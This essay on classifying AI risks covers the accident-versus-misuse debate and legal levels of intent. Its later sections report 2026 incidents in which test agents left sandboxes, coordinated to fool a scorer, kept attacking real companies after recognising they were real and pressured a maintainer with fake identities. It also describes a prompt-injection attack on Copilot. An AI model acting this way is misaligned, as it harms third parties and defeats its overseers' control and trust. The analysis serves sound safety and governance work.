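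A survey can also include an option for risks its designers didn't list, so that respondents can show how much of the danger they think lies outside the list. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's 2021 survey of AI safety and governance researchers included "other scenarios" alongside the named routes to an existential catastrophe, which would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. If a respondent to such a survey divides 100 points among the scenarios and gives "other" 20, she thinks the list covers about four-fifths of the danger.

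Her answer may well be too low, because people tend to underestimate what a list omits, as experiments with fault trees have shown. It also doesn't identify the missing scenario. Two respondents who each give "other" 20 points may have different dangers in mind, or just a general feeling that the list is incomplete. The researchers would need to ask them to describe the scenarios, and then classify each one.

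### Searching without a list

Red teaming means attacking an AI system, or trying to misuse it, to find its weaknesses. A tester with a fixed list of tests might ask a model for malware and record whether it complies. In open-ended red teaming, the tester has no such list and might give an AI agent an ordinary task in a copy of a company's network, then examine everything it did. The tester could discover that the agent had connected to a supplier's computers, which nobody had thought to test for.

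Ezell and colleagues describe a red-team attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI agent for office work. The testers put malicious instructions in an email, which caused the agent to reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge. The incident is both an attack by an outsider and, for the user, a malfunction. The test identified a specific path to harm that a developer can try to block.

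Popchanovska and colleagues observe that red teaming is good at finding rare, serious weaknesses but takes a lot of resources and may miss whole classes of risk. The findings also depend on the test environment. If the test network copies only the company's own computers, testers will never see an agent reach a hospital's systems. Because they can't safely let a real catastrophe develop, they have to judge where a smaller failure might lead.

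Scenario exercises can reveal effects beyond the technical system. Participants take roles in an imagined crisis and respond to each other's decisions. In an exercise about the malware, the person playing a hospital manager might disconnect every computer to protect patient records. The person playing the ambulance service would then have to send patients elsewhere, and the next hospital might run out of beds. The exercise could reveal a cascade that no participant foresaw. But the organisers choose the roles, and if nobody plays a hospital, the exercise may stop at the damage to the company.

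Imagined outcomes are also difficult to judge consistently. When reports didn't confirm that harm had fully occurred, Jiao and colleagues marked whether the incident had a plausible worst case. The coders' agreement on these judgements, measured by kappa, was only 0.58.

Language models can list possible harms much faster than people can. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) started with 8,356 generated scenarios about AI agents at work. It added 222 workplace incidents and 11 failures from a study of agent behaviour, then fitted as many of these as possible into an existing typology of generative AI risks. Themes that didn't fit became new subcategories or, where necessary, new main categories. The final typology has 15 main categories and 44 subcategories.

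That is nearly 200 scenarios for every subcategory, so most presumably repeated a theme or varied its details. The real incidents provide some check on the generated ones, but they can't confirm a risk that has never occurred. Fitting as many scenarios as possible into the old typology may also have hidden some that didn't belong there, because a model asked for the closest category will nearly always pick one.

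Sorting plausible harms from far-fetched ones is harder than collecting them. *Farsight* (2024) tested a tool for people designing AI applications, and its user study yielded a list of 895 different harms. Three raters judged the likelihood and severity of each. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with an average kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Raters could easily dismiss an unfamiliar danger because it seems strange to them.

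### Where the sources differ, and what they all miss

The three kinds of evidence are useful for different gaps.

| Source | Gaps it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Past incidents | Harms that already happen but have no category, and categories that coders can't tell apart | Slow or hidden harms, and catastrophes with no smaller version |
| Expert surveys | Listed risks that receive too little attention, and unlisted ones if experts can describe them | Anything outside a fixed list or scale |
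| Open-ended trials | Specific paths to harm that nobody had listed | Anything outside the test environment, the chosen roles or the model's training text |

Lambros and Wilson compared the incident record with the votes of about 29 security practitioners and found little agreement (kappa 0.20, interval −0.16 to 0.57). For example, practitioners ranked "persistent memory poisoning" fourth of the 20 risks, but it ranked 16th in the incident record. In this kind of attack, an attacker corrupts what an AI system remembers between sessions. Lambros and Wilson think the threat is too new to have left many reports.

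Misinformation had the opposite pattern, ranking second among incidents and 13th among practitioners, perhaps partly because it overlaps with other categories. The disagreement is a reason to look more closely at the category, though it doesn't show which source is right. An organisation that used only one source would have had no reason to question that source's ranking.

Agreement between the sources is weaker evidence than it seems because, like typologies that draw on one another, they are not independent. Experts read about incidents, testers read what experts write, and language models learn from texts by both. Repeated classification by one model has a related problem. *The AI Model Risk Catalog (2025)* used a language model to classify each incident three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This removes some random errors, but not mistakes the model makes every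 time.

All three sources also depend on people recognising that something is harmful. If people don't believe that an AI system can suffer, they won't report its mistreatment as an incident, raise it in a survey or look for it in a test. They could also overlook harm to farm animals, or a gradual loss of human control that feels convenient at every step.

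## Why accident and misuse do not divide cleanly

Better news reports would help coders tell careless use of AI from malicious use, but some cases would be hard to classify even with all the facts. Suppose a company knows that its AI system could cause a disaster, hopes that it won't, and releases it anyway because the profits are large. If the disaster happens, it doesn't seem to be misuse, because the company didn't want it, or an accident, because the company knew it could happen.

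### Krueger's argument and the replies

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that an AI catastrophe would probably result from developers deploying AI recklessly, because they gain from it while everyone else shares the danger. In his view, calling this an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses people who should have known better. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he wrote in a comment. He also objected that calling it misuse suggests the developers intended the harm, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people, he wrote, are just somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to humanity for a large personal benefit.

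Many of the replies were about the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later first author on Google DeepMind's typology, noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Steven Byrnes added that the presidential commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Another commenter replied that road-safety specialists are dropping the word because it seems to excuse drivers, so its meaning may vary between fields.

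Krueger conceded that Shah had a good point. But he worried that blaming developers leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, even though competition and profit would still push them to be less careful.

Rob Bensinger defended the division with the example of someone who tries to use AI to become a dictator but can't control the system. Bensinger would call this an accident, because someone's goals don't matter if they can't achieve them at all. The disaster would unfold in much the same way if they had wanted to cure cancer.

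Shah and Byrnes seem right that calling something an "accident" doesn't generally excuse anyone. But Krueger's objection to the two-way division still holds, and he later said it was his main complaint. Defining an accident as any harm that nobody in charge intended makes the division exhaustive, but it puts a company that ignored its own warnings in the same category as one that took every reasonable precaution. Better testing methods might help the careful company, but the other already knew about the danger, so it probably needs a regulator, or the prospect of paying for the damage, to change its behaviour.

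Byrnes accepted that the division between accident and misuse works badly for AI catastrophes. In his example, two countries use AI to fight a war, each system does what its generals want, and the crossfire kills everyone. He would keep a narrower distinction between AI systems that do what their designers wanted and systems that don't, because newcomers often assume that a warning about AI catastrophe must be about villains, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise.

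Bensinger's argument holds only after a complete loss of control. At that point the would-be dictator's politics make no difference to what the system does next, but they may have mattered a great deal earlier. He would probably have hidden the project from inspectors and connected the system to weapons or police networks, which someone working on cancer would have no reason to do. Many failures are only partial losses of control. The attacker whose malware spread to hospitals did damage the company he was targeting, so his goal shaped much of what happened.

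### A ladder of intention

Criminal lawyers don't usually treat intention as a yes-or-no question. Krueger's post includes a slide adapted from the work of Hal Ashton, who studies how legal ideas of intent might apply to algorithms. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Whittlestone co-wrote, also suggested sorting AI risks by the legal levels of fault.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) takes much of the wording from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many US states have adapted. The code ranks four mental states from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence (Open Casebook, *MPC culpability definitions*). The examples for recklessness and negligence in the third column below draw on *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which applies such ideas to companies that rely on AI. The other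 examples are invented.

| Rung | State of mind about the harm | AI example | Malware that reaches hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person aims to cause it | A terrorist uses an AI model to design a pathogen and releases it | The attacker wants to shut down the hospitals |
| Knowledge | The person doesn't aim to cause it but is practically certain that it will happen | A military uses AI to switch off an enemy's power grid, knowing that hospital patients will die | He wants to ruin the company and knows that the hospitals depend on its servers |
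| Recklessness | The person knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it | A company knows its high-stakes AI system may fail and deploys it without any validation | He knows that the code may spread and releases it anyway |
| Negligence | The person doesn't notice a risk that he or she should have noticed | A developer trains a diagnosis model mainly on one demographic group and never considers that it may fail for others | It doesn't occur to him that code which copies itself could leave the company's network |

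Harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen does not involve even negligence, and the commenter on Whittlestone's post would reserve the word "accident" for it. The disasters Krueger has in mind mostly result from recklessness or negligence.

One act can belong on two rungs of the ladder. LawShelf, a site that offers law courses, describes a woman who blows up an aircraft to kill two of the hundred people on board. She kills those two purposely and the other 98 knowingly. Similarly, the attacker damages the company purposely and the hospitals recklessly or negligently. The ladder can record both, but the MIT repository's single code for intent cannot.

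The difference between recklessness and negligence is whether the person was aware of the risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) applies this to developers of AI agents and argues that they have a duty to test their systems extensively before deployment. A developer who skips the tests may be negligent, while one who runs them, finds a serious danger and deploys anyway is reckless. This seems to reward developers for not testing. Courts partly address this by sometimes treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as Ashton notes.

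The number of times a system runs also matters. Suppose an AI agent has a 0.5% chance of seriously harming someone on each run, and the runs are independent. A developer might consider that acceptable for a single run. But the chance of at least one such harm in 1,000 runs is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

A developer who knows both figures is practically certain that somebody will be hurt, but doesn't know who or when. That looks more like knowledge than recklessness, although a court might not add up the risk across runs in this way.

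The ladder doesn't determine how much risk is too much. Every driver puts other people at some risk, and most people accept that. Ashton points out that a 0.5% chance of breaking a window is very different from a 0.5% chance of killing someone, so any standard has to depend on how severe the harm would be.

Bensinger raised a more practical objection to a proposal to replace "accident" with "recklessness". Researchers who don't feel reckless may conclude that the warning isn't about them, and everyone else may argue about the researchers' psychology instead of examining the AI system. So the ladder is probably more useful as an extra column in a typology than as a new set of headings.

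### What "intentional" leaves out

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes" and explicitly excludes accidents and incompetent use.

This definition clearly covers purpose and excludes recklessness and negligence. It is less clear whether it covers knowledge. The *Model Penal Code* defines "intentionally" as "purposely", which would exclude knowledge. In English law, however, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if he knew it was virtually certain. Ashton uses the Law Commission's example of a man who bombs an aircraft to collect the insurance. He has no wish to kill the passengers, but few people would accept that their deaths were unintentional. Ashton warns in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) that a narrow definition of intent can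 turn unacceptable outcomes into "unintended side-effects".

Anderljung and Hazell have a good reason to define misuse narrowly. They want to know when society should restrict AI capabilities, and they prefer to argue from clear cases. But excluding accidents can affect the answer, because they weigh the misuse a restriction would prevent against the legitimate use it would block. Suppose a developer removes a model's ability to write code that copies itself. This stops attackers, but it also stops a curious student whose experiment would have escaped from his computer. Someone who counts only misuse will miss the second benefit and may reject a restriction that was worth having.

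Other measures depend much more on intent. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers could check customers against lists of known scammers and potential terrorists, but the student wouldn't be on either list.

### Whose intention counts

Even a precise definition of intention has to specify whose intention it means. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's wishes. This makes sense in a developer's own safety plan, but it leaves out harm that the developer wants. Suppose a company trains a model to help its managers seize power, and the model does exactly as they ask. This deliberate harm falls outside all four of Shah and colleagues' risk areas. It isn't misuse or misalignment, because neither the managers nor the model acted against the developer's wishes. It isn't a mistake if the model could predict the harm, and it isn't structural, because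 the managers could have prevented it by behaving differently.

An intruder is neither the developer nor an ordinary user. Shah and colleagues say their definition resembles an earlier one by Brundage and colleagues (2018), which covers people who deploy AI to undermine somebody's security and people who compromise an AI system for that purpose. The second part applies when an AI agent follows an intruder's hidden instructions, as Microsoft 365 Copilot did in the red-team test. Someone who classifies such a case by the user's intention alone would record an accident, even though the intruder planned the harm.

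The AI system's own intention is the hardest to deal with. Ashton discusses "hard AI crimes", in which a system learns, without instruction, to do something that would be a crime if a person did it. The law can treat the system as a tool if its owner wanted the crime, but otherwise there may be nobody to hold criminally responsible.

One solution is to look at what the programmer intended. Ashton describes a 2020 case in Singapore, *Quoine v B2C2*, in which a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led to automated trades at about 250 times the going rate. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that they were an obvious mistake. The Court of Appeal asked what B2C2's programmer had known when he set the price in his trading program nine months earlier. The exchange lost the argument because nobody could show he had known that other traders would accept that price only by mistake. The court's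 approach relied on the program always giving the same output for the same input. It would help much less with a system that had learned its strategy, because no programmer would have chosen the price.

*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes looking inside the AI system for evidence about the developer. If a system's logs show it predicted that a way of talking to users was likely to distress them, the developer arguably should have known about the danger. Ashton also observes that investigators with access to an algorithm can sometimes inspect its predictions, whereas a judge can't directly observe a defendant's intent. But some systems make no explicit predictions, and a developer with millions of logs may not have read the relevant one, so the log would usually support a finding of negligence at most.

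A useful incident record would therefore list each actor separately. If an agent followed an intruder's hidden instructions, the record might list the intruder as acting purposely, the user as blameless, and the developer as reckless because it knew about this kind of attack and released the agent without protection.

### Ngo's proposal to merge misuse and misalignment

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) argued for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. A person who uses AI as a tool has to carry out a harmful plan themselves, but they can tell an AI agent to carry it out on its own. From then on, the agent's behaviour may look the same as if it had chosen the plan itself.

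Ngo gave several examples of technical work that applies to both misalignment and misuse. Developers need to monitor AI systems for misalignment and users for misuse, and much of the infrastructure is the same. A misaligned model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave resembles a model with a backdoor, meaning one that an attacker has trained to misbehave when it receives a secret signal. Secret messages between AI systems resemble jailbreaks, which people write to get around a model's safeguards, because both are inputs that make a model do something it shouldn't.

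He also argued that the distinction is a poor guide for policy, because who has the AI matters more. The threat of terrorists with biological weapons may be a reason to restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download. If the main danger is a state's weapons programme, the conclusion could reverse, since the state will have powerful AI anyway and open models might help the defenders. Similarly, a misaligned system on a single rented server is a different problem from one that runs throughout a major military.

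Ngo would replace both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems that tries to gain power illegitimately. Defenders often wouldn't need to know whether people or AI systems were in charge. The category fits the failed dictator well, because investigators could respond before working out whether he was still giving the orders. It fits the malware less well, because the attacker wanted to hurt a company and nobody was trying to gain power over the hospitals. A typology built only around misaligned coalitions would leave out most accidents.

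The main argument for keeping the distinction is that the defences differ. Shah and colleagues try to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors, for example by giving only vetted users access to them. Vetting users does little against a misaligned model, which Shah and colleagues treat as an untrusted insider whose access the developer must limit.

A defence that reduces one danger can even increase the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider future AI systems that are better than people at virtually all intellectual work. Such a system may take power from humanity if it doesn't share its operators' goals, but a few people can use it to take power if it does. They argue that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think other techniques could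 in principle avoid this. A company that measured only the danger from "misaligned coalitions" might not notice that reducing it had increased the other danger.

Ngo's proposal is persuasive for monitoring, where one team could reasonably look for both accidents and misuse. It works less well for deciding how obedient a model should be, because a change in obedience that reduces one danger increases the other. The two categories can also overlap without being merged, as they do in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026).

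### The removal test

An accident–misuse risk combines a deliberate act, such as an attack or work on a dangerous capability, with an outcome that the people responsible didn't intend. Many disasters contain some of both, so one way to test whether the combination matters is to remove each element in turn and ask whether the catastrophe would still happen.

Suppose the malware shuts down most of a country's hospitals. Without the attack, there would be no malware and the hospitals would stay open. They would also stay open if the attack happened without the unplanned spread, though the company would still suffer. The catastrophe needs both the attack and the unplanned spread, so this is an accident–misuse risk. The next table gives the four possible results.

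| Without the deliberate element | Without the unintended element | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | No catastrophe | Accident–misuse risk | Malware meant for one company shuts down most hospitals |
| No catastrophe | Catastrophe | Misuse | Malware meant for most hospitals shuts them down, and also happens to reach some shops |
| Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Accident | An AI system blacks out a country by mistake, while a thief uses it to steal customer records |
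| Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Neither element is necessary | Malware and a faulty update each disable the same hospitals on the same night |

In the last case, the analyst should remove both elements together. If the hospitals then stay open, each element was a separate cause and enough to close them on its own. If they still close, something else caused the closures, and that cause may well be structural.

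To classify each element using the ladder, it seems sensible to count purpose and knowledge as deliberate, and recklessness and negligence as unintended. If an attacker is practically certain that his malware will close the hospitals, the closures would then count as deliberate, even if he says he was only interested in the company.

The analyst also has to define the catastrophe before starting. Take the would-be dictator whose AI system seizes power for itself. If the catastrophe is that an AI system rules the country, removing the loss of control prevents it, so this could be an accident–misuse risk. If the catastrophe is that the people permanently lose their freedom, removing the loss of control still leaves them with a human dictator, so the risk is misuse. Bensinger's label is right if the system would have seized power whatever its owner had asked for, because removing the owner's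 plan would then change nothing.

Removing an element can also mean removing either a single instance or every instance of its kind. If this attacker had stayed at home, another might have released similar malware a month later. The analyst should therefore remove all attacks of that kind when studying a general risk, but only the actual attack when explaining a past incident. In most real cases, removing the element will only change the probability of the outcome, so the analyst must judge how large a change counts.

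The test doesn't determine legal responsibility. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a developer accused of negligence could argue that someone else's deliberate act broke the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the harm. The paper argues that this defence should be unavailable to developers with weak safeguards and should apply only when someone used a sophisticated jailbreak. Even if the defence succeeds, the developer's conduct matters for prevention.

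## When authorised security tests attack outsiders: the incidents of 2026

An accident–misuse risk doesn't require a criminal. Before releasing a model, AI developers regularly test how dangerous it could be by instructing it to break into computers. In 2026, several developers and a government institute found that models in such tests had also attacked real companies or people nobody had chosen as targets.

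### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) and published a technical report in August.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a specified weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do, and refusals make a model look less capable than it is. It therefore ran the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests, and with models less inclined to refuse them. To prevent harm, OpenAI relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access.

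Agents began reaching the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users. They ran their own code on 41 of the units that process datasets, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also used credentials left exposed online to access a few accounts on other services. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

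The agent counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public with more safeguards.

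OpenAI and METR give different explanations of why the agents acted as they did. In July, OpenAI wrote that the models broke in to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. Its August report again says that the agents were looking for solutions, and calls their behaviour "reward hacking", in which a model earns its reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer they expected to face. Stealing answers was a secondary motive. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they already had what they needed to submit. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't using any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting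 the flags.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the findings that agents most often said they joined to learn about the scorer, but that some were looking for solutions to particular tasks. METR's account is probably closer to the truth, because it explains why agents that already had the flags kept going. But it also has weaknesses. METR had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI also agreed the list of questions and could redact non-public information.

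The motive affects what the agents might do next. An agent that is only trying to get an answer has no reason to continue once it has one, but an agent trying to fool its examiner has a reason to attack any system that might be involved in examining it.

### Similar cases at other organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environments, had left the machines online.

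The three models involved behaved differently. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued anyway. An internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

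Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry for a fictional company's computers to install. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that the model had not yet discovered when it published the package. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Although the intended target was fictional, the incident is close to the example of malware that was meant for one company and reached hospitals.

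The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them had escaped from a sandbox, and it hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted too literally.

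Less is known about the cases at Meta and Google. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. Fortune (2026) reports that Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model also changed the company's internal systems. A news report quoted by Willison (2026) says Google has confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May, again in a test that Irregular ran.

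In all these cases, people directed a system to attack something, the boundary around the test failed, and the system used the same skills on a third party that nobody had chosen. OpenAI's agents broke through their boundary, while somebody had left a way out open for the models from Anthropic and Meta. At AISI, the only boundary between the agents and outsiders was an unstated assumption about what the task allowed.

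The published counts don't show how often this happens. AISI counted 10 runs in 122, or 8%, and Anthropic counted 6 in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But every AISI run had open internet access, while Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model could have obtained it. AISI's ten runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The rate also differed between models. Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which it ran 35 times.

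### The Hugging Face case in four schemes

The table shows how four schemes would classify the Hugging Face break-in. The OECD published its classification, and the other three are inferred from the schemes' definitions.

| Scheme | Classification | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's four areas | Misalignment | The agents knew that the attack was outside their task |
| MIT's causal variables | AI, intentional, before deployment | The coder treats the agents, rather than OpenAI's staff, as the cause |
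| Critch and Russell's tree | Bigger than expected, or wilful indifference | Whether "the technology" is one research prototype or OpenAI's models in general |
| OECD's incident monitor | AI incident | Harm had already occurred |

In the DeepMind scheme, misuse requires a user who acts against the developer's wishes. OpenAI was both user and developer, and it didn't want anyone to attack Hugging Face. That leaves misalignment or a mistake, depending on whether the system knowingly caused harm. METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, so the incident fits the misalignment category.

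Anthropic's cases are harder to classify. A model that attacks a real company because it was told that everything around it is simulated has made something close to a mistake, since the harm depends on a fact outside the system. Once Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real, misalignment described its behaviour better. A single run can therefore move from one area to another partway through, even though the model's actions stay the same.

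Under MIT's variables, how a coder classifies intent depends on which entity they name as the cause. A coder who names AI will choose "intentional", because the agents broke in deliberately to achieve a goal. A coder who blames the people who built an insecure sandbox will choose "human" and "unintentional". The code for timing is also uncertain, because the research model was never released but GPT-5.6 Sol was.

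Critch and Russell's tree classifies harms to a whole society, and the harm to Hugging Face was far smaller, so the case fits only as a small-scale analogy. If the technology is the research prototype, its creators presumably expected it to have little effect on society, and the case belongs with laboratory leaks under "bigger than expected". If the technology is OpenAI's frontier models in general, the case falls under "wilful indifference", a much harsher description of the same event, because the company expects a major impact and acknowledges substantial risks but intends no harm.

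The OECD's label depends on the outcome. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* gives an AI-generated explanation that a malfunction led to realised harm, which it counts as disruption of critical infrastructure. The monitor applies this standard unevenly in its two entries for Meta's single case, which a tally of entries would count twice. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred but still labels the case an incident because it considers the attack itself a harm. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) cites harm to property and disruption of operations.

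None of the four labels shows that people had told the agents to attack something. A search for misuse would miss the case, and a search for misalignment would list it with cases of agents misbehaving during office work.

### Applying the removal test

There was no catastrophe, so the outcome for the removal test is the break-in at Hugging Face. The unintended element is that the agents left the test; had they stayed inside, they would have attacked only practice software. The deliberate element is OpenAI's decision to give agents attack tasks with reduced safeguards. According to METR, all or nearly all of the agents in the attack had started with an ExploitGym task, so this particular break-in wouldn't have happened without the test. Both elements were necessary, so the case has the structure of an accident–misuse risk.

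The answer is less clear for the general risk, where an analyst has to remove every attack test. In May, OpenAI agents with ordinary training tasks had also gone outside their limits. One had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't open, and it tried to break into an internal service to reach the internet. Another needed a file of protein data and searched Hugging Face for it with a user's exposed credential. Nobody had asked either agent to attack anything, so small intrusions can happen without the deliberate element. A break-in on the scale of July's may need an attack task, but the only evidence is that every known case involved one.

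An analyst could also keep the attack task and restore only the safeguards. OpenAI tried this afterwards and found that running the agents with the instructions and software of its public products could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the reduced safeguards contributed a great deal, but restoring them might not have been enough. A hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and a few agents made the discoveries that let hundreds of others join in.

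The result is clearer for the malicious package from Mythos 5. Without the attack task, the model would have had no reason to write the package, and without the unintended internet connection it couldn't have published it.

### Whether this is just poor containment

Some people think these events need no new category. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, called the Hugging Face case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" (McKerchar (2026), in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*). Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, although it admits the line isn't sharp.

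Much of the evidence supports them. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They made some fixes, and cyber tests resumed two days later. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Hendrycks and colleagues' heading "organisational risks" covers all of this.

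The test was also badly designed. OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and METR cites the test designers' estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, readers argued that ExploitGym was a significant cause of the agents' behaviour and that developers should retire it. AISI's results suggest this is only part of the explanation, because some of its agents attacked outsiders even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

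The number of cases may also make the problem look more widespread than it is. Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic’s July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* that the first two disclosures didn't establish an industry pattern. More organisations have since reported cases, but Irregular was involved in the tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google, which account for seven of the breached organisations, so those cases may have had much the same cause.

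*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, argues instead that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly ordinary. The agents' behaviour gives this view some support. Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined, even though they recognised that it was wrong. A better sandbox would have contained them without making them any less willing to attack.

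The two explanations also suggest different remedies. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. OpenAI's agents had clear instructions about the permitted method and put enormous effort into getting around them, so clearer instructions would probably do much less for a model like that.

The existing headings are probably good enough for the people who run these tests, because they need to secure the network and watch the agents whatever the failure is called. A typology could also do without a new heading if it recorded whether someone had directed the system to attack and whether that person had permission. Without that record, a company that thinks of misuse as a problem with bad customers has little reason to examine its own testing team.

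### Small harms and possible catastrophes

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. The known damage is mostly stolen credentials, some private data and code, and the cost of cleaning up. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and METR found that OpenAI's agents were nearly always trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and so refused to join it. AISI warns that it can't say how likely such behaviour is outside testing, where models normally have more safeguards.

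The choice of victims is more worrying. OpenAI's agents picked Hugging Face because it might hold information about their test. Anthropic's research model got into one company because that company's application was easy to break into. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the test setup would have kept either of them away from a hospital that seemed useful or was poorly protected.

Luck and other people's vigilance also limited the damage. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. At AISI a human reviewer caught the malicious code, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Anthropic didn't find its April break-in until late July, and the two organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything.

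It is still unknown whether the agents would have done something more harmful in different circumstances, which is the most important question for catastrophic risk. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover that question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how those motives arose in training.

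OpenAI could stop its agents by ending the test, because the models ran on its own computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, imagines a case where nobody could do that, in which personal assistants belonging to many different people exchange emails and shared documents. He argues that these would have all the ingredients of a worm, meaning malware that spreads by itself. Nobody has shown that such a worm would work, but the agents in July did pass working attacks to hundreds of others that had started out separately.

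## Malicious acts that go out of control, and accidents that help attackers

Unlike the people who ran the security tests of 2026, real attackers want to hurt people, but they make mistakes too. One of the most expensive cyberattacks so far probably reached far more victims than the attackers wanted. An accident can also happen first, and an attacker can then take advantage of it.

### Attacks that spread past their target

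NotPetya is a close precedent for the malware that an attacker aimed at one company and that also shut down hospitals. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, describes how Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, broke into the Ukrainian firm behind M.E.Doc, a popular accounting program. The hackers hid NotPetya in a software update and activated it on 27 June 2017. It spread by itself from the firm's customers to other machines and destroyed their data. Its ransom demand was a deception, because no decryption key existed.

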